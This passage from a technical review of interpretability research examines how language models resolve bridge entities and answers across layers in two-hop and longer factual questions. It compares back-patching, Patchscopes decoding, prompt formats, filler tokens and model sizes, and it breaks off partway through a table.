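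LLaMA 3 8B, which has the longest delay, fits the hypothesis best. Shi's injections worked up to about layer 10 in a version of this model. In LLaMA 3 8B's failed queries, the bridge entity first becomes decodable at layer 11.9 on average, so it seems to appear just after reading has begun. The agreement is encouraging, but the two studies used different queries and different ways of detecting the bridge, and an error of one or two layers would eliminate the agreement.

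In LLaMA 2 13B, successful back-patches at the mention-end token came mostly from low source layers. If the model had identified John Lennon only in the upper layers, the useful states should have come from there. Moving a state from one low layer to another seems more likely to give the model a second chance to identify Lennon, which is how Biran and colleagues interpret these cases. At the final token, the successful states came mostly from upper layers and worked best when patched into low ones. This fits their account better, because it lets the model use its lower layers again for the second lookup.

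In five of the six models, the first sign of a transfer to the final token also came earlier in failed queries than in correct ones. For LLaMA 3 70B, it came at layer 20 on average in failed queries and layer 29 in correct ones. This would suggest that in failed queries, the final token collects information from "Imagine" before the model has resolved the bridge entity.

But the knockout test used different standards for correct and failed queries. In a correct query, a blocked connection counted as important only if the model stopped giving the right answer. In a failed query, any change in the generated text counted. If the model's wrong answer changed from "Cynthia Powell" to "Cynthia Lennon", another name for the same person, the test would register a transfer. The looser standard produces more hits and, because only the first hit counts, earlier ones. In LLaMA 2 7B, the test found a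 transfer in 95% of failed queries and 86% of correct ones. The difference in standards explains this gap more easily than a real difference between the groups does. Measuring the change in probability of the model's original answer would treat both groups alike.

Many of the failures may also happen after the second lookup. Patchscopes decoded the correct answer at the final token in 33–65% of failed queries, depending on the model. The method's extra layers may have produced some of these answers. But if even half were present in the original run, the model had often found the correct answer, such as Yoko Ono, and then output something else.

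Liu and colleagues explain back-patching differently. They think models recall facts from several parts of a chain at once, so the answer can receive some support in early layers before the model has worked through each hop. They explain layer-order inversion the same way. On their account, a state from a higher layer contains more information about the answer, and moving it to a lower layer strengthens this early recall. The repair would then not require the bridge entity to be resolved late.

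Some of their evidence supports the general idea. When the models failed a question despite knowing each individual fact, entities from later hops were harder to decode in early layers, especially at the final token. They also replaced individual states in a normal run with states from a run with noise added to the head entity. In GPT-J, this replacement lowered the probability of the answer more in early layers near the end of the prompt than at the head entity. In the stronger Llama 3 8B, the effect near the end was much weaker. They didn't test their explanation of back-patching separately, so it is only a plausible alternative.

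Researchers could test the two explanations against each other. If back-patching at "Imagine" works by making John Lennon available in an earlier layer, then inserting the model's own representation of Lennon in that layer should correct the answers to the same queries. Under Liu and colleagues' account, a state that also contains information about Yoko Ono should work better than one that represents only Lennon. At the final token, researchers could back-patch a state and block attention to "Imagine" in the layers above the target layer. If this still corrected the answers, the correction couldn't depend on rereading the bridge entity from "Imagine" in those layers.

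Shi has already run a test close to the first of these. On the 213 chains with their original facts, inserting the right bridge entity at one layer in the reading window raised accuracy from 51% to 68% in Qwen2.5, from 43% to 57% in Llama-3 and from 45% to 58% in Qwen3. The net gain is a quarter to a third of each model's failures. These gains are better evidence that a faulty bridge entity causes some failures than the back-patching rates are, because they don't depend on searching for the best pair of layers for every question.

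They don't show that the bridge entity came late. The state at "Imagine" might come to represent John Lennon only after later tokens have started reading from it, or it might never represent him in a form they can use. The same injection would help in either case. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare the state with the model's own representation of Lennon at every layer of each failed query. Shi made that comparison for the fine-tuned facts and found that the state had come no closer to the new entity at any layer in the window, so in those failures the state seems never to have represented the bridge entity.

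## Judging whether the hops resolve in order

If a model finds Yoko Ono by way of John Lennon, it has to identify Lennon first. The usual map therefore predicts that the model resolves the bridge entity before the answer. Researchers can check this by comparing the layer where the bridge entity first becomes decodable at the mention-end token with the layer where the answer first becomes decodable at the final token. In all six models that Biran and colleagues tested, the answer became decodable after the bridge on average, by 3.6 to 9.2 layers. They expected longer chains to work similarly but tested only two hops. Liu and colleagues tested chains of up to four facts, and in many of them the answer became decodable first.

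### What the sequential account predicts

Suppose the bridge entity is first present at the mention-end token after layer $b$, and the answer at the final token after layer $a$. Attention in any layer works on the output of the layer below, so if the answer depends on that bridge entity,

$$a \ge b + 1.$$

A tie therefore breaks the rule, as does a reversal. A longer chain has more lookups between the first bridge and the answer, so the gap between $b$ and $a$ should generally grow with the number of hops.

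The model may resolve the hops in order even when the answer appears to be decodable before the bridge entity. It may have resolved the bridge entity earlier, at a token the experiment didn't examine. The answer may also appear twice, first as an early guess and later as the result of the lookups. If "Yoko Ono" is decodable by association at layer 4 and the lookups produce her name at layer 20, the first decodable layer is 4, even though the output depends on the later result. To contradict the sequential account, an experiment would have to show that the answer the model uses was resolved before the bridge entity was resolved at any position that could have supplied it.

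### Layer-order inversion

Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes, with the same settings as Biran and colleagues, on MQuAKE questions for which the model got both the full question and each individual fact right. They decoded hidden states at the last token of the head entity and at the final token. The table gives the average first decodable layer, without filtering.

| Hops | Llama 3 8B: first bridge at head entity | Llama 3 8B: answer at final token | GPT-J: first bridge at head entity | GPT-J: answer at final token |
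|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.61 | 10.11 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| Three | 4.08 | 4.64 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| Four | 5.61 | 4.24 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge becomes decodable before the answer in both Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, as predicted. In Llama 3 8B, the gap between the first bridge and the answer shrinks from 5.5 layers on two-hop questions to 0.6 on three-hop questions. On four-hop questions, the answer comes 1.4 layers before the first bridge, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. The three-hop averages show this inversion only for the second bridge, which becomes decodable at the head entity at layer 7.41, after the answer. In GPT-J, the first bridge comes before the answer at every chain length.

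As mentioned at the start, the answer is decodable at the head entity's last token in Llama 3 8B from layer 5.20, about five layers before it is decodable at the final token. The usual map doesn't predict this. The model may resolve the answer, Yoko Ono, at "Imagine" and then copy it to "is". The second lookup would then happen at a different token, but still after the bridge is resolved.

Averages can hide differences in order between questions, so Liu and colleagues also compared the two layers within each question, for Llama 3 8B only. They could do this only for questions where both the first bridge and the answer were decodable. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

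| Hops | Correct questions | Both entities decodable | Answer strictly earlier | Answer earlier or in the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 609 | 258 | 37.2% (31.5–43.3) | 42.6% (36.8–48.7) |
| Three | 330 | 185 | 46.0% (38.9–53.1) | 58.9% (51.7–65.8) |
| Four | 275 | 116 | 69.8% (61.0–77.4) | 80.2% (72.0–86.4) |

Liu and colleagues report no inversion on two-hop questions. On average, the bridge does appear before the answer, but the answer came first in more than a third of the individual questions. For example, if the answer appeared at layer 3 and the bridge at layer 8 in 37% of questions, and the bridge appeared at layer 3 and the answer at layer 14 in the rest, the averages would be 4.9 for the bridge and 9.9 for the answer, close to the reported values. The averages in *Hopping Too Late* could come from a similar mixture.

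The rise from two hops to four is too large for sampling error to explain. The rise from two to three is less certain because the intervals for strict inversion overlap.

### The recall-and-extract account

To explain these results, Liu and colleagues extend the three-step account of single facts. They propose that shallow MLP sublayers recall many possibly relevant facts at once, and that attention in deeper layers selects the ones that answer the question. Recall builds up from layer to layer at a single token (which they call vertical recall) and along the sentence as each token gains more context (horizontal recall). For example, by the end of a question about the official language of somebody's country, the context already favours "English", even if the model has not identified the person.

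They describe the probability of the answer as a sum over routes. In simplified form, for a chain of $n$ hops,

$$P(\text{answer}) \approx P(\text{chain}) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i + P(\text{direct})\,p_{\text{direct}} + \text{other routes},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that lookup $i$ succeeds and $p_{\text{direct}}$ is the probability that direct recall gives the right answer. Suppose that the model takes each of the two main routes half the time, each lookup succeeds with probability 0.8 and direct recall with probability 0.3. With two hops, direct recall produces 32% of the correct answers. With four, it produces 42%, because a longer chain has more places to fail. The account therefore explains why inversion might become more common in longer chains, though nobody has measured these probabilities in a real model.

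On this view, the sequential route is only the most likely of several, and the account also covers shortcuts. This flexibility is also a weakness, because a mixture of routes with unknown weights can fit almost any order in which the hops first become decodable across layers.

The interventions described earlier copied states from a run with a noisy head entity into a normal run. They were meant to show that early recall affects the output. In GPT-J, early states near the end of the question mattered more than states at the head entity, and the difference grew in longer chains. In Llama 3 8B, the head entity mattered much more.

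The decoding results therefore don't match the intervention results. Llama's decoding averages show inversion relative to the first bridge and GPT-J's don't, but in the interventions, early states near the end of the question matter most in GPT-J.

The intervention also can't isolate an early answer. It removes information about the head entity, but the noisy run has the same relation words as the normal one, so a guess of "English" based only on "official language" would remain. The damage in GPT-J shows that the head entity information reaches the end of the question early and matters there, but the model could still use it for lookups in later layers.

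### Could accidental matches produce the inversion?

The answers to long chains are often easy to guess. In *MQuAKE* (2023), one four-hop chain runs from Xbox Live through Microsoft, Satya Nadella and Hyderabad to Asia, and another runs from Winnie the Pooh to English. A Patchscopes output is far more likely to mention Asia or English by accident than A. A. Milne, the first bridge in the second chain. Liu and colleagues give countries and cities as examples of such coincidences.

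Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, measured how much such coincidences can contribute. They trained a model on invented people with shuffled attributes and used Patchscopes to decode each person's favourite sport. They inserted every hidden state at all target layers and counted a success if any output named the right sport. This succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 19% when they gave a model only the text and sampled the same number of answers. For board games, the figures were 27% and 19%. For foods and drinks, both methods scored about zero. Li and colleagues attribute the successes to the small number of common sports and games.

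A rate of this size could account for the four-hop result. Suppose that the first bridge always becomes decodable at layer 6 and that the answer has a 20% chance of an accidental match at the final token in each layer. The answer would come first in

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

of questions, and its average first match would be at layer 5. The reported values are 69.8% and layer 4.24.

The rate of accidental matches is unknown. Li and colleagues prompted the model for a sport, which makes an accidental match more likely than a prompt that allows any kind of entity. But the MQuAKE study sampled three outputs for each pair of layers, which gives three times as many chances of an accidental match per hidden state.

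In the unfiltered averages for three-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the answer first became decodable at the head entity's last token at layer 2.63, before the head entity itself at layer 5.34. The answer's early average is hard to explain except by noise or loose association.

Liu and colleagues tried to remove accidental matches with two filters based on how similar each output is to the original question. The global filter keeps the most similar 10% of outputs across the whole dataset, and the local filter keeps the most similar 10% for each question. With the local filter, the answer in the three-hop case above moved from layer 2.63 to layer 6.79, which is after both bridges. On four-hop questions, the answer still came before the first bridge, but the gap shrank from 1.4 layers without filtering to 0.8 with the local filter and 0.2 with the global one.

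The filters give some support to both sides. If the four-hop matches were accidents unrelated to the filter, discarding nine tenths of the outputs should have pushed the average first match to around the middle of the network. It moved by only 0.9 to 1.5 layers. But similarity to the question is a poor test of whether a match is accidental. If the question asks about an official language, an output about the English language is fairly similar to it even when the hidden state had nothing to do with English, so the filter may keep the accidental matches it should remove.

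A baseline for an unrelated entity, such as Spanish when the answer is English, would be a better check, but Liu and colleagues report none. Zahedi and colleagues included one for their questions about US cities. A state from another question was among the top five words at the final token in at most 16% of cases at any layer, and it was never among them at the city's name.

Even a match that beats this baseline might come from the decoding run rather than the original one. Li and colleagues taught facts about fictional people only to the model that did the decoding, and it still gave the correct attributes for 24–50% of hidden states from a model that had never learned them. Some of these answers may have been correct by chance, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) likewise found that familiar language patterns can override the contextual information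 Patchscopes is supposed to reveal. An early state at the final token might contain little more than "official language", and the decoding run might supply "English".

### Missing bridges and guessed answers

The percentages for individual questions leave out more than half of the two-hop and four-hop questions that the model answered correctly, because Patchscopes did not decode both entities. For four hops, strict inversion occurred in about 81 of the 116 questions where both entities were decodable. Across all 275 correctly answered four-hop questions, the share would be 29% if none of the excluded questions were inverted and 87% if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the overall share depends heavily on the excluded questions.

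Reading the first bridge at the end of the head entity adds to the uncertainty. MQuAKE has several phrasings of each question, and in some of them the relation comes after the head entity. In "the child of Winnie the Pooh's creator", the model has not yet processed "creator" when it reaches the end of "Pooh". The mention of the bridge ends at "creator", and Milne might be decodable there several layers earlier than at "Pooh". Some of the inversions could disappear if the bridge were read at the end of its mention.

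There is also reason to doubt that most of the correct four-hop answers came from four lookups. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested recent large models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families on questions built from facts they could recall, with written reasoning switched off. The models correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions but at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. On MQuAKE, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 41% of the four-hop questions for which it could recall every fact, and even GPT-J answered 19%. These small, older models are unlikely to be better at combining facts. More likely, many MQuAKE answers are easy to guess from the question's wording or from part of the chain.

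Models can sometimes combine more than two facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* used questions with less obvious answers, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly without writing out any steps. These results come only from the models' answers, so they don't show which layers resolved each hop.

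More generally, a model's accuracy is weak evidence of how it reaches its answers. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) used the logit lens to look for intermediate results in a 3B Llama 3 model. Across its tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to how clearly these results appeared ($r^2 = 0.22$). If many of the correct four-hop answers are guesses, inversion in those questions is weak evidence of how a model works through a chain when it does so.

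### What the sequential account can still claim

The strongest response to the inversion results is evidence that an answer can be decodable early and still depend on the bridge entity. In Zahedi and colleagues' questions about cities outside the US, the capital was usually decodable no later than the country, yet the answer still depended on the country. Replacing the country at the city's name redirected the answer more often than replacing the city (98% of pairs compared with 85%). For US cities, the same was true of replacing the state (92% compared with 65%).

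Some of Liu and colleagues' own results also fit an ordered process. At the final token, the answer became much easier to decode in the deeper layers, as we would expect if the lookups finished there. With the local filter, the entities in Llama's three-hop chains appeared at the head entity in the right order, at layers 4.67, 6.68 and 6.79. In four-hop chains, only the second bridge was out of order. In deeper layers, the state at the head entity was also less like the states from single-fact questions about earlier facts in the chain and more like those from questions about later facts.

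Models can learn to resolve hops in order. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained models on artificial chains of up to four hops and found that they looked up the bridge entities layer by layer. Models trained directly on such chains may learn a more orderly method than models trained on ordinary text, so this result doesn't show whether Llama does the same. The study's method would also suit pretrained models. It replaced states with those from a chain that differed in only one entity, which measures the effect of each hop separately.

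A similar test could settle the disagreement for a given set of questions. It would need chains with answers that are hard to guess, each paired with a second chain that has the same relations but a different first bridge and answer:

1. Find the first layer at which the answer is decodable at the final token more often than the paired answer.
2. In a later layer, replace the first bridge at its mention-end token with the one from the paired chain, and check which answer the model gives.
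3. In a separate run, leave the bridge alone and replace the early state at the final token with the one from the paired chain.

If the output changes to the paired answer in step 2 but stays the same in step 3, the early answer was a by-product and the model still needed the bridge. If the output changes only in step 3, the model relied on information that had reached the final token before the step 2 replacement. This result would support direct recall if the first bridge was not yet decodable anywhere in the question. If both replacements change some outputs, the model probably uses both routes.

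## Comparing prompt formats

Most of the evidence for the usual account of where each hop is resolved comes from queries that put the head entity last, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A query for the same two facts can use a different word order, which changes what the model has processed by the time it reaches the end of the descriptive mention ("the performer of Imagine").

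| Form | Query | Earliest token that settles the bridge | Relation words up to that token | Earliest token that settles the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Of" | The spouse of the performer of Imagine is | Imagine | spouse, performer | Imagine |
| Possessive | Imagine's performer's spouse is | performer | performer | spouse |
| Clause | The spouse of the artist by whom Imagine was performed is | performed | spouse, performed | performed |
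| Question | Question: Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine? Answer: | Imagine | spouse, performer | Imagine |

These entries follow from the causal mask, so they don't require an experiment. They are only lower limits, since a model can do either lookup at a later token. It can also guess earlier. For example, in the clause form, "the artist by whom Imagine" already suggests John Lennon, although the sentence could still continue with "was covered".

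The possessive form differs most from the others. "Imagine's performer's spouse is" and "Imagine's performer's birthplace is" match up to "performer", so the hidden states there are identical. Yoko Ono can be present at "performer" only as one of many associations with Lennon or the song. The lookup that selects her has to happen at "spouse" or "is", whereas in the "of" form it could happen at "Imagine". Possessive queries would therefore be a good control for the very early answers that Liu and colleagues decoded at the head entity. If an answer appears just as early at the song's name in a possessive query, it can't come from completed lookups.

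### Possessive queries

The most detailed measurements of possessive queries are in *Back Attention*, which traced predictions in LLaMA 2 7B with a method called logit flow. The method treats each dimension of an attention head's output as a neuron, alongside the neurons of the MLP sublayers:

1. Score each neuron by how much its output makes the predicted token more likely.
2. Take the 300 attention neurons with the highest scores and find the MLP neurons in lower layers that activate them most strongly. These may contribute to the answer without favouring it directly.
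3. Add up the scores for each layer and token.

The score in the first step is

$$\text{Imp}(v) = \log p(s \mid h + v) - \log p(s \mid h),$$

where $v$ is the neuron's output, $h$ is the hidden state that enters its layer, $s$ is the predicted token and the probabilities come from the logit lens.

The study first applied logit flow to 889 single-fact queries such as "Mozart's mother is", with the answer "Maria", and identified four stages:

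1. **Entity subject enrichment:** MLP neurons at "Mozart" add information about him.
2. **Entity attribute extraction:** attention neurons at "Mozart" draw features from this information. They cover both Maria and Mozart's father, Leopold.
3. **Relation subject enrichment:** MLP neurons at "mother" and "is" process the features further.
4. **Relation attribute extraction:** attention and MLP neurons at "mother" and "is" combine the features with the relation and produce "Maria".

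The knowledge used at "Mozart" is mainly in layers 7–20, and the knowledge that produces "Maria" is in layers 20–31, counting from 0. Here the selection of the answer has already begun at the relation word, whereas in the older account of single facts, attention selects the answer at the final token.

The causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting the state at "mother", so this state is the same in "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The upper layers at "mother" therefore hold "Maria", which is now the bridge entity, in a form close to the output.

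Correct two-hop answers seem to make little use of the bridge entity present at the end of its description. The relation words contributed much less than in single-fact queries, and the study suggests that the final token mostly collects features directly from the head entity. The model might therefore do both lookups at "is". Logit flow can't confirm or rule this out, because it scores neurons with the logit lens, which can miss a bridge entity encoded in a form suited to a further lookup.

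The study also examined 568 queries in which all three entities are people. It compared how the model ranked the answer (Leopold), the bridge (Maria) and the person it would name if it ignored the first relation (Mozart's own spouse, Constanze). The answer ranked highest of the three in 52.3% of queries, the bridge in 42.4% and the third person in 5.3%.

The first relation word had more influence when the model preferred the bridge. In activation patching on LLaMA 2 7B, this position accounted for 5.4% of the total effect in wrong answers and 1.7% in correct ones. The shares were 18.0% and 5.0% in Llama 3.1 8B, and 21.5% and 11.2% in Llama 3.2 3B.

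The proposed explanation resembles Biran and colleagues' account of late first hops. The final token takes information from "mother" at about layer 28, where "Maria" is almost ready for output, leaving only layers 28–31 to look up her spouse. Those layers make "Leopold" more likely, but the information from "mother" makes "Maria" even more likely.

Some of the difference between right and wrong answers is expected, because in the failed queries the model predicts the bridge's name, which it holds at the "mother" token. The measurements identify a source of the wrong answer, but they don't show that the model would have answered "Leopold" without it. Blocking the final token's attention to "mother" in the top few layers would test that.

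The Mozart example hints that the information at "mother" would be useful if it arrived at an earlier layer. The study's added component, trained to feed high-layer states into layer 6, drew mainly on layers 27–30 at "mother" in that example, but this is only one query.

The study also describes possessive queries as harder than "of" queries, but it doesn't compare accuracy on the two formats using the same facts. Models also name the bridge instead of the answer on non-possessive queries. Shi's conventionally fine-tuned models did so in 25–56% of their errors.

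### The last word of a description

When a description is a clause, its last word may be a poor place to look for the bridge. Shi encountered this while training models to represent a new entity at the end of descriptions. Some early descriptions ended in a verb or preposition, as in "the continent where X is located". Training pulled the word "located" itself towards the new entity, and on some three-hop chains the model then wrote "located" as its answer. Noun phrases such as "the country of citizenship of X" and possessives such as "X's country of citizenship" avoided this, and accuracy on the affected chains rose from 69% to 92%.

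This finding concerns training, so it doesn't show where an unmodified model resolves the bridge in a clause. But it is a good reason to examine the name inside the clause as well as the last word.

The models' training on noun phrases and possessives carried over to other wordings. About three quarters of Shi's 213 test questions contained none of the trained descriptions word for word, and some used clauses such as "the country where Yulia Lipnitskaya holds citizenship". Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 69% of the questions without a verbatim match, compared with 75% of the rest. At layer 24, the state at the end of the description was closer to the new entity than to the old one in every case. At least after this training, the end of a clause can represent the bridge much as the end of a noun phrase does.

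### Questions that end in "Answer:"

A full question adds tokens after the description. In the example above, the question mark, "Answer" and the colon can all attend to "Imagine", so an experiment that examines only the colon may miss a lookup at the other two.

The prompt's form also affects accuracy. On the same 213 chains with their original facts, Qwen2.5-7B answered 51% correctly when they were written as sentences to complete and 40% when they were written as questions ending in "Answer: The answer is". Shi didn't compare where the model resolved each hop in the two forms.

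Kim and colleagues used questions ending in "Answer:" in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They looked for attention heads that carry the bridge entity towards the answer, scoring heads higher if they mattered when the model had to find the bridge and mattered less when the prompt named it. They then replaced each candidate head's output with its average to check that the answer became less likely.

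The attention heads that passed were mostly in layers 14–38 of Llama 3.1 70B and layers 47–57 of Qwen 2.5 72B, which both have 80 layers. In Llama, 70 of these heads were common to all five languages. Disabling them together cut the typical probability of the right answer by a factor of about 5 to 8, depending on the language, while disabling random heads in the same layers changed it by about 5% at most. The test covered whole heads, so it shows which layers are involved but not which tokens the heads connect. A head that carried information about the head entity could also pass.

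Kim and colleagues also found almost entirely separate sets of heads for Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. On average, two languages shared 1.7% of their combined heads in Llama and 5.7% in Qwen. Word order might be part of the reason. Korean, Japanese and Chinese put the possessor first, so a question about the capital of Rod Laver's country begins with Laver, as in an English possessive, while Spanish puts the possessor last. In Llama, the only pairs that shared any heads were Korean with Japanese and Chinese with Japanese, which fits this explanation. But Spanish also differs from these languages in its script and vocabulary, and probably in how much of it the model saw in training. English would allow a cleaner test because it permits both orders.

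A model sometimes fails a question in one language even though it can combine the same facts in another. Kim and colleagues took questions that Llama answered correctly in English but wrongly in a second language, and doubled the output of the shared heads. This corrected 37–52% of the answers, while doubling random heads corrected about 10%. In Qwen, the figures were 12–35% and about 5%. Strengthening the transfer can sometimes compensate for a less favourable wording, but the experiment doesn't show what went wrong in the original run.

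### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Filler tokens give the model more positions without adding content. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed dots or counting sequences between the question and "Answer:" in prompts for two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Of the tasks in the table below, only the letter task has the form of a two-hop factual question, though its second step is spelling. The last two columns show accuracy without and with filler.

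| Task | Example | What it requires | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter position | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | A fact, then a letter of its name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| One-fact addition | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | A fact, then arithmetic | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | Two independent facts, then arithmetic | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
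| Equations | A variable defined through other variables | Arithmetic on numbers in the prompt | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% (easier version) |

In the letter task, the bridge entity is a city or a chemical element. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens and found its name, or part of it, among the top two word tokens in 67% of DeepSeek V3's correct examples and 62% of Kimi K2's. They combined the readings from all the filler dots and the upper half of the layers, so these figures don't locate the bridge at a particular position or layer.

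In the one-fact addition task without filler, DeepSeek V3's answer position gave the question the most attention in layer 40, at 15.8%. With filler, that share fell to 3–4% in the same layer, while the filler received 13% with ten dots and 18% with a hundred. The dots attended to the question in the middle layers, so information could pass from the question to the dots and then to the answer.

In two-fact addition, the first number was easiest to decode at the first few dots and the second number at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer.

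One experiment tested whether the filler affects the answer by replacing what later tokens could read from the dots with the corresponding information from another question. In one-fact addition with a hundred dots, the other question's answer rose from about rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. Similar tests on two-fact addition and the equations also changed the ranking. The dots probably help carry the bridge in the letter task too, but no such test was run on it.

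The causal mask prevents filler dots after the question from changing any hidden state inside it. If the instructions and worked examples stay the same, the capital becomes decodable at "Haryana" in the same layer with or without dots. Filler also adds no layers, so it can't return a bridge entity that was resolved late to the lower layers, as back-patching does. It may give the model more chances to make a lookup, or more places to keep intermediate results.

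Filler before the question didn't help, as expected, because those tokens can't attend to the question. But extra positions don't fully explain why filler helps, since in one-fact addition, scrambled numbers or letters helped less than sequences in their usual order.

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports larger gains on factual chains. With a count from 1 to 300 after the question, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 17% to 31% and from 5% to 7%, respectively. Repeating the question several times worked about as well. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting for switching off its reasoning, so its figures depend on a workaround. These tests measured only the models' answers, so they don't show where either lookup happens.

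Repeating the question also lets each word in the second copy draw on the whole first copy. In a repeated possessive query, the model has already processed "performer" and "spouse" when it reaches the second "Imagine", so it could resolve both the bridge and the answer there. If possessive queries are harder because the relation words come late, repeating the question should help them more than it helps "of" queries.

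### Facts in the prompt

When the prompt states both facts, the model can copy them instead of recalling them. Decoding "John Lennon" from a hidden state is then weak evidence of a lookup, because the name is already in the text.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer transformer on chains of this kind, with one attention head per layer. Each sequence contained five unrelated chains of symbols and ended with the head entity of one of them. For the running example, the chain would be "Imagine → Lennon" followed later by "Lennon → Ono", with "Imagine" again at the end. The trained model found the answer as follows:

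1. In layer 1, each name on the right of an arrow copies the name on its left. The first "Lennon" now also carries "Imagine", and "Ono" carries "Lennon".
2. In layer 2, the final "Imagine" attends to the token that carries "Imagine" and copies "Lennon" from it.
3. In layer 3, the final token uses "Lennon" to find the token that carries that name, and copies "Ono".

Both hops therefore take place at the final token, one layer apart. Skipping all the MLP sublayers hardly affected accuracy, whereas models that recall stored facts rely heavily on these sublayers. The prompt format partly determines where the hops occur, because the query is a single token and there is no descriptive mention where the model could resolve the bridge first.

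Guo and colleagues gave LLaMA 2 7B chains with invented names and found that adding one unrelated chain halved the probability of the right answer, as if the model were choosing between the two chains at random. After they fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts with one unrelated chain, it also handled prompts containing five chains in total. They interpret this as a sign that it had learned the same step-by-step method as the small transformer, but the evidence is indirect, since another method might generalise equally well. They didn't locate the hops in a pretrained model.

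Supplying the facts in the prompt can make questions with many hops much easier. In the tests that used counting as filler, all the models were at or near chance when answering four-hop questions from memory. But when the prompt included a table of the possible facts for each hop, with the problem and tables repeated, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of four-hop questions. It could solve these by matching strings, so the result is weak evidence of how it combines facts from memory.

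### Written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, the bridge entity becomes part of the text. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name enters the network at the bottom layer, and finding his spouse becomes a single-fact question that the model can use every layer to answer.

Brauer and colleagues compared filler to written reasoning on the equations, using DeepSeek V3 and 500 examples for each format. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position, with earlier steps in lower layers. With 25 dots as filler, the values spread across the dots, still with earlier steps in lower layers. With written steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it.

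If factual queries follow the same pattern, "John Lennon" should become decodable at the token before his name and "Yoko Ono" at the token before hers. The lookups could still begin earlier, since Zahedi and colleagues sometimes decoded the answer to a two-hop question in Gemma-3-4B-it before the model had written any reasoning.

### Missing comparisons on matched facts

To isolate the effect of format, an experiment would have to use the same facts, model and reading method throughout. Shi's comparison of sentences with questions does this for accuracy, but researchers don't seem to have done it for the location of the hops. Several comparisons would be straightforward in an open model:

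- Ask for the same facts in the "of" and possessive forms, and replace the bridge at the end of its description in each. If the final token of a possessive query collects its information directly from "Imagine", the replacement at "performer" should have little effect.
- Compare "the performer of Imagine" with "the artist by whom Imagine was performed", and measure the clause at both "Imagine" and "performed".
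- Turn the same sentence into a question, then block attention to "Imagine" from the question mark, "Answer" and the colon separately.
- Add dots to factual two-hop queries, and exchange the states at the dots between queries with different bridge entities. Repeating the question would allow the same test at the second copy of each word.
- State the two facts in the prompt for one run and leave the model to recall them in another. A false but consistent pair of facts would show whether the model uses the prompt or its memory.
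- Let the model write out its reasoning on the same queries, and check whether changing the bridge entity before the model writes its name still changes the final answer.

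## Comparing model sizes, depths and training

Researchers can compare models of different depths by using relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 9, for example, is more than a quarter of the way through a 32-layer model but only about a ninth of the way through an 80-layer one. The table below gives relative depths for the average layers that Biran and colleagues obtained with Patchscopes on correctly answered queries. The bridge entity is decoded at the mention-end token and the answer at the final token.

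| Model | Layers | Relative depth of bridge | Relative depth of answer | Gap in layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 7.3 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 9.2 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 4.6 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 3.6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 8.7 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 8.5 |

Relative to model depth, the bridge entity appears earlier in the larger LLaMA 2 and Pythia models than in the smaller ones, but later in the larger LLaMA 3 model. The answer appears earlier in the larger model of each pair, but by less than a tenth of the depth. All three pairs would shift in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance.

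The model family seems to matter more. LLaMA 2 7B, LLaMA 3 8B and Pythia 6.9B all have 32 layers and are similar in size, yet the bridge entity first appears at layer 8.9 in both LLaMA models and at layer 5.4 in Pythia. Differences in training could explain this, but so could a larger share of easy queries in Pythia's correct subset, which has only 173 queries, less than half as many as either LLaMA model's.

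Comparing models by relative depth is fair only if a deeper model stretches the same process over more layers. The LLaMA 3 pair is the best test of this, since the other pairs differ by at most eight layers. Scaling the 8B model's results, layer 8.9 for the bridge and 13.5 for the answer, to 80 layers would put them at about layers 22 and 34. The 70B model's actual averages are 27.1 and 30.7, much closer to these predictions than to the 8B model's layers.

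The 70B model has the smallest gap between bridge and answer of the six, at under four layers. This is only weak evidence that large models look up the second fact in fewer layers, because the queries that the models answered wrongly don't show the same pattern. When Patchscopes found the right answer in those queries, the gap was 6.7 layers in the 70B model and 5.3 in the 8B model. Patchscopes also makes 240 attempts per source layer in an 80-layer model, compared with 96 in a 32-layer one, so accidental early matches are more likely in the larger model.

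### Where reading ends

Shi measured where later tokens stop depending on the mention-end token in four models, including one with 14 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers in its published configuration.

| Model | Reading ends | Relative depth | Layers left |
|---|---|---|---|
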